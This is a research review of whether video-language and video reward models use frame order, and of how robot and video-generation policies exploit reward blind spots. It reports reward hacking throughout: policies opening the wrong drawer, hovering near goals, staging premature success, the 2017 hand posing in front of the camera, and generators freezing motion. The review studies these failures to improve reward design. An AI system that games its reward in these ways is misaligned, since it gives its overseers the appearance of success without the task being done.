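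Temporal perplexity measures whether a caption needs more than one frame, not whether it needs the frames in order. Extra frames may help because they show an object, such as a spoon, that isn't visible in the first, and they would show it in any order. The "hacking" occurs while a model learns from captions and doesn't involve a video reward model.

### Pairs of videos that only order can separate

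A stricter test uses questions that nobody can answer from an unordered set of frames. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 600 items, each with two videos whose static content is nearly identical and two questions whose answers differ between the videos. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, which guessing achieves 6.3% of the time. People scored 98.2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.2%, the best of more than 20 models, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 19.7%.

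Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, built a larger test, DyBench, with 1,507 pairs of videos. Some pairs consist of a clip and its reversal, others show movement in different directions, and others show two events in opposite orders. A model must answer correctly for both videos in a pair. Both groups repeated their tests with shuffled frames:

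| Test | Model | Original order | Shuffled | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBlind | GPT-5 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| DyBench | GPT-5.1 | 44.9% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| DyBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DyBench | Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.4% | 10.2% | 13.3% |

The shuffled scores are below chance because a model that gives the same answer to both videos always fails the pair, while random answers are sometimes both right. Almost all of these models' success depended on frame order. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe current models as "time-blind", but GPT-5's results suggest that it uses frame order, though often badly.

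Accuracy on DyBench depends on the kind of movement. For reversible actions such as opening and closing, Qwen3-VL-8B got 70.8% of the pairs right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 92.3%. For direction of movement, they got only 18.2% and 36.8%. A reward model built on Qwen3-VL therefore starts out fairly able to distinguish an opening drawer from a closing one, but much less able to detect which way a cup is moving.

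Speed is harder still. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same family, in *ORDO*. It answered 15.7% of the speed and frequency questions in the TOMATO benchmark correctly, compared with 24.4% for guessing. On TVBench, which has a wider range of questions about time, its accuracy was 56.1% with frames in order, 37.6% with frames shuffled and 28.9% with frames reversed. Reversal probably lowers accuracy more than shuffling because the model recognizes the reversed order and gives the answer that fits it.

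The choice of test can affect results as much as the choice of model. *Static Content First, Dynamics on Top* (2026) reports results for a system that searches for the clip matching a sentence. On one set of Something-Something clips, the system ranked the right clip first in 78.7% of searches with frames in order, 59.3% with frames shuffled and 36.0% with frames reversed. On another set from the same dataset, the same type of system scored 48.1% in order, 44.4% shuffled and 39.8% reversed.

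A poor score can also come from how frames are sampled or how their features are read out. *Caved or Convinced* (2026) points out that a model can read the order of two brief events only if at least one sampled frame falls in each. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.2% on TimeBlind at one frame per second, 56.2% at five and 49.7% at ten. In *RESUME* (2026), averaging the frame features from Qwen2.5-VL gave a clip and its reversal exactly the same score, because averaging ignores order. A readout that weighted the same kind of features by time changed its top answer on at least 75% of clips.

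### Losing order sensitivity during reinforcement learning

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked Qwen3-VL-8B as it was trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions about videos. The model is the policy in this experiment, not a reward model. Of the reward for its written answers, 90% depends on matching an answer key and 10% on using the required format.

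Xu measured reliance on static cues with 640 questions about the order or progress of events. Each question had five possible answers, and none of the questions came from the training set. The model answered each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. Xu's "visual-hacking score" is the share of questions on which the two answers agree. A score of 1 means that shuffling never changes the answer, while random answers to the shuffled clips would give about 0.2.

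The score stayed between about 0.75 and 0.78 for the first 16 training steps. It then rose, mostly between steps 16 and 24, and settled at 0.91. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve and settled at 0.90.

Xu then subtracted a penalty of size λ whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled clip. The results, averaged over the later part of each run, were:

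| Penalty λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy, frames in order | Correct and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Xu thinks the shortcut had inflated the model's accuracy and the penalty removed that inflation. The score fell by 0.43 between the first and last rows, while accuracy fell by only 0.27.

The reward formula lets the model avoid the penalty without getting any better at following events, either by making mistakes or by answering shuffled clips erratically. With λ = 1, a properly formatted answer earns 1 if it is correct and changes after shuffling, 0 if it is correct and does not change, and 0.1 if it is wrong, so a wrong answer earns more than a correct one that stays the same. The share of questions that the model answered correctly with an answer that changed after shuffling rose from 4% without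 the penalty to 17% with λ = 2, but erratic answers to shuffled clips would also raise that share. A paired test such as DyBench could show whether the model got better at following events or only avoided the penalty.

The score has a similar weakness. A viewer can answer some questions about order from shuffled frames, for example because a half-eaten meal must come after a full plate. A model that gets better at such questions will change its answers less often when the frames are shuffled, which would raise the score without any loss of ability.

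Xu also tested when to start the penalty, training checkpoints from the unpenalized run for 50 more steps each with λ = 1. When this training started before the rise, the score fell to 0.60. When it started during the rise, the score ended between about 0.74 and 0.78, and when it started after the rise, the score stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that the penalty works best if it begins early. However, a run with the same penalty from the beginning still climbed to 0.89 before falling to 0.67 over its 150 steps, which suggests that 50 steps may be too few to judge a late start. Each comparison rests on a single run, and Xu used only one model and one form of penalty.

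### Ordered, shuffled and missing frames

Sadhu and Cooper ran a broader experiment with four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on questions about CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects. Other versions of the training used puzzles made from real videos, such as putting shuffled pieces back in order, or a mixture of both. They tested each model with frames in order, with shuffled frames and with no frames.

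Gains in accuracy need to be compared with a control without video. On 105 CLEVRER questions, training on CLEVRER raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 37.1% to 41.9% with frames in order, from 40.0% to 42.9% with shuffled frames, and from 17.1% to 27.6% with no video. The improvement was clearest without video, at 10.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 20.6). The interval for the gain with ordered frames, −5.6 to 15.1, includes zero. The gain without video could come from better formatting, from learning which answers are common, or from reasoning about the text.

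The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, by contrast, was 12.4 points more accurate with ordered frames than with shuffled ones after the same training, with an interval of 2.7 to 22.0. Across all models and tests, 38 of 41 such intervals included zero. Sadhu and Cooper warn that this does not show that order makes no difference. Half of the intervals were more than 10 points wide, so they could easily include zero even if ordered frames gave an advantage of a few points.

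These results do not contradict Xu's, because one measure can change without the other. If shuffling makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed. Correct frame order also gave Qwen3-VL-8B no measurable advantage on CLEVRER before training, so the test could not have shown the model losing one.

Training on CLEVRER alone also lowered the 8B model's accuracy on questions about time in real everyday clips from 70.7% to 44.0%. When Sadhu and Cooper added questions about real videos to the training, accuracy fell by only one point.

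A separate experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the correct answers. Accuracy on CLEVRER was higher after supervised fine-tuning (71.3%) than after reinforcement learning (67.4%). The advantage of ordered over shuffled frames was 2.8 points smaller after reinforcement learning, but the interval for this difference included zero.

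### Training with flipped and reversed videos

Rewarding correct answers gives a model no particular reason to use frame order when a static cue is enough. Du and colleagues give it one with counterfactual relational policy optimization, which also trains the model on a copy of each video that is flipped left to right or played backwards.

First, a language model reads each question and its answer, without the video, and decides whether flipping or reversing the video would change the answer. Reversal changes the answer to "Is the drawer opening or closing?", but not to "What colour is the drawer?" The model in training then gives eight answers for the original video and eight for the altered one. Apart from a small reward for format, the rewards are:

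original video: c + 0.3 · c · b̄

altered video: 0.5 · (b + 0.3 · b · c̄)

c is 1 if an answer to the original video is correct and 0 otherwise. b is 1 if an answer to the altered video matches or differs from the original correct answer as it should, and 0 otherwise. The bars mark averages over the eight answers to each video. Suppose six answers to the original drawer video correctly say "closing", and four answers to the reversed video say something else. Each correct answer to the original earns 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15, and each suitable answer to the reversed video earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.75), or about 0.61.

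The method needs no new labels because it only specifies whether the answer should change. This also makes the signal weak, since any wrong answer other than "closing" earns the same reward as the correct one, "opening". The original videos push the model towards correct answers, and questions such as the one about colour discourage it from changing its answer every time.

An earlier method, T-GRPO, gives correct answers a bonus when the model does at least as well with ordered frames as with shuffled ones. Du and colleagues point out that this bonus can cancel out, because the training algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every correct answer earns 1.3 instead of 1 and every wrong answer still earns 0, the differences from the average and the standard deviation both grow by 30%, so the normalized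 rewards don't change.

On DyBench, the new method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 50.4% to 58.1% of pairs. T-GRPO reached 54.5%, so its bonus may be more effective than the calculation implies. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers reached 52.4%, which, in contrast to Xu's result, shows that such training does not always make a model worse at using order.

Accuracy also rose from 59.7% to 70.5% on pairs with two events in opposite orders, a change that Du and colleagues never used in training. For direction of movement, it rose only from 18.2% to 19.8%, even though the training included flipped videos.

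Luan and colleagues start from the training data instead. They require that any set of frames, ignoring order, be equally likely under either of two labels. For example, every clip of a ball speeding up is paired with the same frames in reverse, which show the ball slowing down. A model without access to order can only guess between the two labels, however long it trains.

They trained small add-on modules for three models on 4,000 synthetic clips built on this principle. Accuracy on TOMATO rose by 21.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 13.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 17.3 for Molmo2-8B. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by 4.9 to 7.6 points, although accuracy on one of them, MotionBench, fell slightly. The same training with shuffled frames changed the average by less than one point, so the gain came from frame order, not just from more training.

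Luan and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal features contained information about speed. Before training, a simple classifier using features from the middle layers of Qwen3.5-9B could tell accelerating from decelerating objects with 84% accuracy, but the model itself was right only 52% of the time when choosing between the two words. After training, the model was right 90% of the time, while the classifier's accuracy had barely changed. Most of the necessary information was therefore already in the model before training, but it had not affected the model's answers.

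### Answering a question and scoring a claim

A reward model has to turn such information into a score. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B loses much of its order sensitivity at this step. They tested the same facts about the order of two events in several formats. When asked which event came first, the model was right 64% of the time. When it scored a correct description and a reordered one separately, it gave the correct one the higher score only 52% of the time. It distinguished correct events from incorrect ones more than 90% of the time in every format.

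The score was the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" when asked whether a description fits the video. Choi and colleagues split the scores for each video into a midpoint, shared by the correct and reordered descriptions, and a gap between them. Suppose the correct and reordered descriptions score 3.2 and 2.8 for one video, and 1.1 and 0.7 for another. The gap is 0.4 in both, but the midpoints are 3.0 and 0.9, so the reordered description of the first video outscores the correct description of the second. They found that the midpoint varied about twice as much between videos as the gap did.

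A reward model usually scores each rollout separately, and training then compares those scores. Differences between videos that have nothing to do with frame order can therefore outweigh the small part of the score that reflects order.

Choi and colleagues trained the model to score a correct description higher than reordered versions of it. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct description outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 50% is guessing. Averaged over three test sets, this rate rose from 71.7% to 79.0% for order errors and from 86.9% to 92.4% for content errors. When they repeated the training with randomly assigned order labels, the model still reached 91.6% on content but only 49.7% on order.

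## How optimization turns an appearance cue into wrong behaviour

What a policy learns from a reward model depends on which rollouts the model scores alike, which failures it scores too high, and which of those failures the policy can produce. We can work out much of this with simple algebra before training a policy.

### Rewards that ignore frame order

Suppose that a reward depends only on which frames a rollout contains and how often each one occurs. Then for every reordering σ of the T frames,

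R(x₁, …, x_T) = R(x_σ(1), …, x_σ(T)).

A reward model that averages single-frame features ignores the order of the frames, as does a network of any size that receives them as an unordered collection. A rollout that opens a drawer therefore gets the same score as its reversal, in which the drawer closes. Changing the instruction from "open the drawer" to "close the drawer" may change the scores, but both change by the same amount.

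Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe rewards in general as a lossy compression that gives different behaviours the same score. In their example, a flawed evaluator cannot tell a valid proof from a fabricated one. Usually nobody can list the behaviours that a reward fails to distinguish, but an order-blind reward is known to give the same score to every reordering of a rollout's frames.

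Real robots rarely produce exact reversals. A gripper pushes the front panel to close a drawer and pulls the handle to open it, so single frames from the two rollouts differ, and a model could learn to use that difference. The starting state can also help, because if the drawer is open at the start of every episode, a frame that shows it shut must come from after the robot closed it. Unordered frames can then show that the drawer was shut at some point, but not that it stayed shut.

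Some designers deliberately remove frame order. Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives a vision-language model the frames of a rollout in random order and asks how complete the task is in each. Gumbsch and colleagues explain that shuffling makes the model use the content of each frame instead of its place in the sequence. Without shuffling, a model could do well on successful demonstrations by giving each frame a higher number than the last. A version of the prompt in Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, also includes the instruction to "evaluate each frame independently" and fixes the first frame's reward at 0. A model that follows this instruction must give a half-open drawer the same score whether it is opening or closing, so GVL prevents the frame-order shortcut but loses some dynamic cues.

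A reward that uses only the last frame can distinguish opening from closing, because one rollout ends with the drawer open and the other with it shut. However, the reward doesn't depend on how the robot got there. A robot that shuts the drawer gently gets the same score as one that knocks a glass off the counter on the way, if the broken glass is out of view in the last frame.

### Averages, maxima and the last frame

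Many reward models score every frame, and the designer must then choose how to combine the scores. That choice can reverse the ranking of rollouts even when every frame score is correct. The table shows three invented rollouts of eight frames each.

| Rollout | Frame scores | Average | Maximum | Last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | .2, .3, .4, .5, .6, .7, .8, 1.0 | .56 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hovering near the goal | .2, .4, .7, .7, .7, .7, .7, .7 | .60 | .7 | .7 |
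| Goal reached, then lost | .2, .4, .7, 1.0, .8, .5, .3, .2 | .51 | 1.0 | .2 |

Averaging scores the hovering rollout higher because it spends more time near the goal, while the successful rollout reaches the goal only in its last frame. This ranking depends on when the episode ends. If both rollouts continued, with the successful one staying at 1.0 and the hovering one at 0.7, their averages would tie after one more frame and the successful one would lead after two. Averaging is therefore most likely to favour hovering over success when episodes stop at the moment of success.

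Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that a similar problem affects a reward that looks safer. It pays the policy for each gain in progress, Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), where Φ(sₜ) is the model's progress estimate for state sₜ. Added up without discounting, the gains equal the final progress minus the initial progress, so success beats hovering by .8 to .5. But reinforcement learning usually multiplies rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The total over an unlimited number of steps is then

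Σ γᵗ [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(s₀).

The first term on the right is a weighted average of progress, so the policy again earns reward for staying in states that score well. Tan and colleagues call this a "semantic trap" because a safe, nearly finished state can be worth more than a risky attempt to finish.

Tan and colleagues avoid this problem with potential-based reward shaping, which gives the policy a reward of γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) at each step. These shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the policy does, so they can guide learning without changing which policy is best. That depends on a separate reward of 1 for completing the task. On three real-robot tasks, policies trained with the full method succeeded 85.0% of the time on average. Without the corrected shaping rewards, the average was 41.3%, and Tan and colleagues report that the policy reached "good-enough" states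 and stagnated there.

The mathematical guarantee is narrower than it seems because the same model also determines when the task counts as complete. The robot receives the completion reward once estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model assigns 0.96 to an almost-shut drawer, the policy has no incentive to close it fully.

Hovering can occur without a learned reward or a camera. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a 1998 example in which a bicycle-riding robot received reward for moving towards a goal. The robot learned to ride in small circles near the goal, collecting unlimited reward without reaching it. Potential-based shaping prevents such circles from yielding net reward, because moving away loses at least as much reward as coming back gains.

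Taking the maximum removes the advantage of hovering, but the third rollout in the table keeps full credit after it loses the goal. That is wrong if the task was to close a drawer and the drawer springs open again, but right if the task was to ring a bell. Liang and colleagues make this distinction when they label robot videos for their benchmark. They withdraw credit for a placement that must last if the robot undoes it, and keep credit for a required action after the robot moves on. A simpler set of labels, which adds up credit for completed actions and never withdraws it, gave different final values from theirs in over a third of the executions.

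### How optimization reweights behaviour

Bad behaviour can spread even when the reward ranks success first. The reason lies in the objective with a KL penalty, average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Define a new policy π* that gives each rollout τ the probability

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where r(τ) is the rollout's reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

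average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. This is the exponential tilt, and 1/β is its strength. For any two rollouts a and b, it gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If opening and closing a drawer get the same reward, training does not change how often the policy does one relative to the other. But if both score higher than leaving the drawer alone, the policy will do both more often, including the one the instruction did not ask for.

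The same formula applies to classes of outcomes. The tilt multiplies each class's share by the average of exp(r/β) within it, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. When the tilt is weak, a class's share grows exactly when its mean reward is above the mean of all rollouts. Luo and colleagues state more generally in their CRITICHACK study that an outcome's share grows when it outscores the rollouts it can replace. A failure can therefore become more common without outscoring success, as long as it outscores the other failures.

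Their drawer task shows how this works. The instruction is to open the middle drawer, and a wrong-object failure opens the upper one instead. Before training on the reward, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Robometer gave successes a mean score of .64 and wrong-object failures .61, compared with .32 for all rollouts. The remaining failures must therefore average about .18. At a tilt strength of 2 (β = 0.5), and with every rollout scored at the mean of its class, the calculation is:

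| Outcome | Initial share | Mean score | exp(2 × score) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | .62 | 30% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | .48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | .98 | 47% |

Success and wrong-object failures both become more common, while other failures become rarer. Luo and colleagues' trained policies moved in the same direction. At the same strength, a ground-truth reward of 1 for success and 0 for any failure would raise success to 61% and reduce wrong-object failures to 7%.

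Using class means is a simplification. The exponential function gives extra weight to high scores, so a class with widely varying scores grows more than it would if all its scores equalled the mean.

The small gap between .64 and .61 matters only when the tilt is strong. The next table extends the calculation and adds a second initial policy from the same study, one already shaped by training on learned rewards. This policy succeeded in 23.0% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6%. These wrong-object failures scored higher on average than its successes (.70 versus .63), and the mean across all its rollouts was .34.

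| Tilt strength | First policy: success | First policy: wrong object | Second policy: success | Second policy: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 36% | 30% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 40% | 59% |
| 30 | 75% | 25% | 15% | 85% |

For the first policy, wrong-object failures eventually decline, but at strength 30 they are still more common than at the start. For the second, success rises and then falls below its starting level. A developer who checked only the success rate at strength 2 would see an improvement in both cases. With real scores, the effect of a strong tilt depends on which outcomes get the very highest scores, and class means may not show that.

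The formula assumes that training can exchange any rollout for any other, but real policies may not allow this. In another of Luo and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to stack a particular cube, and the initial policy chooses a cube by its position. Training can most easily change which position the policy chooses, so stacks of the wrong cube mainly replace stacks of the right one. Suppose that right stacks score .7, wrong stacks .5 and everything else .1. Wrong stacks might score well above the overall mean and still become rarer, because they score less than the right stacks they would replace.

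The tilt also cannot create new behaviour, because it multiplies initial probabilities, and a rollout that the initial policy never produces stays at probability zero. Training a whole network can produce new behaviour, so Luo and colleagues treat the tilt as a first approximation in that case.

### The simulated hand of 2017

In a well-known early example, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a policy's behaviour and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the policy to increase the predicted reward. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to grasp it.

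*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) attributes this to the single viewpoint from which people watched. A flat image gives little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. If some early clips happened to line the hand up with the object and people preferred them, training would make such positions more common, even if the policy had no notion of a viewer.

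The judges watched moving clips, so ignoring frame order does not explain their mistake. More frames from the same camera might not have helped. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The announcement shows the behaviour in an animation but does not report how often it occurred.

Another camera can also supply the missing information. Tan and colleagues used their reward model to classify 180 real-robot rollouts as successful, partly successful or failed. It was right 83.9% of the time with one view and 92.8% with several. They attribute the difference mainly to cases where something blocked one of the views.

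### Exploits and what permits them

The table lists the main ways a policy could earn a high score while doing a task wrongly. It separates exploits seen in trained policies from those inferred from wrong scores on recorded behaviour.

| Exploit | What the reward fails to check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staged or premature end state | Whether the final arrangement is really complete | Observed in a trained policy by Gumbsch and colleagues |
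| Harmful path | What happened before the last frame, or whether it was safe | Inferred from excessive scores for unsafe robot behaviour |
| Goal reached, then lost | Whether the goal still holds at the end | Inferred from wrong scores on recorded videos |
| Wrong object | Which object the instruction names | Observed in trained policies by Luo and colleagues |
| Motion without effect | Whether the movement changed anything | Inferred from wrong scores on recorded videos |
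| Camera illusion | Depth, or anything hidden from the camera | Observed in a trained policy by OpenAI, with human judges |
| Freezing or hovering | Whether the policy is still advancing | Observed in trained policies by Tan and colleagues |

The first row is based on a simulation experiment in which Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy to fit a nut onto a peg, using only an unmodified vision-language model's success labels as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the policy did not complete the task in any of five runs. The model tended to label attempts as successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. In a task that involved moving a can, it also labelled as successful 26.1% of demonstration clips that ended before the task was complete.

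Evidence on harmful paths is less direct. According to Liang and colleagues, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy found on a real robot that learned reward models scored unsafe behaviour too highly, even though people rejected it. Training on such scores would not teach a policy to avoid that behaviour, and under the tilt it would become more common if it outscored the alternatives.

Greater order sensitivity would help with only some of these exploits. An order-sensitive model can detect that a goal was reached and then lost, or that the robot broke something on the way. It can still misidentify the drawer the instruction refers to, or miss a gap that the camera does not show. Motion without effect is almost the opposite of a static appearance shortcut, because the movement looks right and the last frame shows the failure. For example, when a robot wipes a table with an empty gripper, the stain is still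 there in the last frame.

Freezing has a counterpart in generated video called motion collapse, in which clips lose their movement because the reward favours still or smooth frames.

### Cues that a policy can bring about

A reward model may respond to many irrelevant cues, but a policy can exploit only those that its actions affect. Suppose a kitchen background adds 0.2 to the score of every rollout. In the tilt formula, this multiplies every rollout's weight by the same number, which the rescaling cancels, so the policy learns the same behaviour as it would without the added score.

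This cancellation fails when a score is compared with a fixed threshold. In filtering, an extra .2 can push failed rollouts over the cut-off and into the training data. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode once the success probability passes .6, so a background that raised this probability could end episodes too early.

The environment also determines which flaws in a reward a policy can exploit. Dharna and colleagues retell how an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* never finished the race. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% higher than the human average. They argue that the agent would probably not have learned this if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. Similarly, a policy cannot learn to open the wrong drawer in a cabinet with only one drawer.

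A policy can exploit a cue that it did not create. In another case from the same collection, an agent learning to play *Pokémon Red* was rewarded for each game screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left the first room and then stayed in a part of the starting town where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept changing the picture. Its developer solved the problem by requiring a larger difference. The reward was a simple image comparison rather than a learned video model, but a robot rewarded by such a model could similarly point its wrist camera at whatever raises the score. A video generator has even more freedom, because it produces the background along with everything else.

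### When a static reward is enough

A reward based on the last frame is adequate when the end state fully defines the task. In practice, this involves several conditions:

- The starting state never already satisfies the instruction, or the model also receives the first frame.
- The camera shows the part of the scene that decides success.
- The end state lasts, so that the last frame does not catch a passing moment.
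- Every way of reaching the end state is acceptable.

Closing a drawer often meets all of these conditions. Shaking a bottle does not, because the bottle may look the same afterwards. Carrying a full cup across a room may fail the last condition if the robot spills some of the contents.

Even then, the model has to interpret the last frame correctly, and this was the difficulty in the drawer task. One of the ground-truth rewards that Luo and colleagues used for comparison is itself static. It divides the middle drawer's final opening by 54 millimetres and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It does not use the order of events, yet it correctly gives no credit for opening the upper drawer. However, it gives full reward for opening both drawers, regardless of any harm this does.

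The success test for the stacking task covers slightly more than one moment. The right cube must rest on the block, without the gripper touching it, for the last three control steps of the simulation. This excludes cubes that the robot is still holding in place or that are only passing through the correct position.

A single final frame can show which drawer is open, so opening the wrong drawer is a mistake about a static cue. Luo and colleagues checked this by changing the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts that opened the middle one, which suggests that it recognised the action of opening a drawer but did not account for which drawer the instruction named.

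## Reward models for generated video and the loss of motion

A video generator makes a clip to fit a text prompt by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. If the prompt asks for a hand closing a drawer, the generator can raise its score from the reward model by drawing a sharper kitchen, and it can leave the drawer still if movement would lower the score.

Developers often train generators with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes a clip more likely if it scores above the average of the clips generated for the same prompt. In *Video Generation Models*, a survey of such training, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out that reliable labels for movement are scarce and expensive. Developers therefore depend on substitute measures and learned evaluators, which may be biased.

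### Pairs of clips that differ in one property

Reward models for generated video usually learn from people's choices between two clips. The clips differ in sharpness, content and movement at once, so a model can often predict the choice without using movement. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by pairing a generated clip with a copy that is worse in one property. A reward model should score the original higher.

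The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight alterations. Two alterations reuse frames from the original clip. Temporal Shuffle takes the 1,000 clips with the most movement, cuts each into six segments, and rearranges the segments so that none stays in place. Frame Hold keeps 8 to 12 of the clip's frames and repeats each until the next kept frame, which makes the movement stutter. The other six alterations generate new frames, for example by giving the same prompt to a weaker generator.

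The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the original higher. The last column averages all eight alterations.

| Model | Temporal Shuffle | Frame Hold | Weaker generator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8 | 71.6 | 77.9 | 73.3 |
| PickScore | 45.0 | 54.2 | 89.6 | 69.7 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 47.7 | 49.5 | 88.2 | 68.4 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 52.6 | 54.3 | 86.7 | 68.1 |
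| VideoScore v1 | 49.5 | 39.8 | 81.5 | 66.2 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 54.2 | 34.9 | 82.4 | 64.5 |
| VisionReward | 27.7 | 31.7 | 86.3 | 58.0 |
| VideoScore2 | 38.2 | 35.9 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| LiFT | 11.9 | 8.9 | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.1, as a judge | 58.9 | 64.7 | 85.5 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as a judge | 57.1 | 60.8 | 82.6 | 69.3 |
| People | 100 | 93 | 98 | 96.4 |

Six of the nine reward models did no better on shuffled clips than the 50% expected from guessing, partly because a tie counts as an error. LiFT gave both clips the same score in 61% of all pairs, and VideoScore2 in 27%. Without ties, four of the nine were below 50% on shuffled clips, and VideoReward was still the best at 61.0%. Counting ties as errors makes sense for training because equal scores give GRPO no signal to favour the original.

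GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B also did only slightly better than guessing on shuffled clips, so the weakness is not specific to models trained as video rewards.

Temporal Shuffle tests slightly more than order, because rearranging six segments also creates up to five abrupt jumps. People may have noticed the jumps instead of the wrong sequence of events. The reward models mostly failed to penalize either.

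Increasing the input from four frames to the most each model accepts raised mean accuracy by only 1.5 points on Temporal Shuffle and 4.4 on Frame Hold. VideoReward, however, gained 16.9 points on shuffled clips to reach 66.1%, the highest result of any model. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each lost more than six points.

A developer could not have learned this from existing benchmarks. Across the nine reward models, the rank correlations between Temporal Shuffle and five published benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to +0.37. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate link remains possible. But the two UnifiedReward models, which led two of those benchmarks, scored close to chance on shuffled clips.

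On three of the benchmarks, Li, He and colleagues predicted people's choices from the names of the two generators alone and were right for 74% to 78% of pairs. VideoReward did worse on all three. A model can therefore score well on such a benchmark by recognizing a good generator's style, without judging movement, much as a model could score well on UCF101 by recognizing a piano.

### A ladder of progressively frozen clips

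A reward model that misses a change in order does not by itself push a generator towards stillness. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether rewards favour clips that move less. They studied video editors, which receive a video and an instruction, such as to change a walking person's clothes. The person should keep walking unless the instruction says otherwise.

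For each edited clip, they built a motion ladder of four versions with the same length:

- the original edit
- hold-2, which keeps every second frame and shows it twice
- hold-4, which keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times
- a frozen clip, which repeats the first frame throughout

The capture rate is the percentage of cases in which one of the three suppressed versions gets the highest score. Random scores would give 75%, because three of the four versions are suppressed.

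The study's main reward combined three common measures: how well the edit follows the instruction, how well it preserves the source, and how consistent the frames are over time. The reward's capture rate was 97% on 120 edits from the VE-Bench benchmark, made by eight editors.

| Reward | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 | 100% |
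| Similarity of neighbouring frames | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Composite | | | | | 97% |
| Composite without consistency | | | | | 62% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, text alignment | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |

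Random scores would give a capture rate of 75%. Compared with that, the rates for VideoScore and VideoReward's overall score suggest insensitivity to motion more than a bias toward still clips. The composite without its consistency term does somewhat better than chance. The consistency measures are strongly biased toward still clips, and so, surprisingly, is VideoReward's motion-quality head, which gave frozen clips its highest average score. VideoReward's text-alignment head scored them lower, perhaps because a frozen clip no longer shows the action in the text. The overall score hides this disagreement between the two heads.

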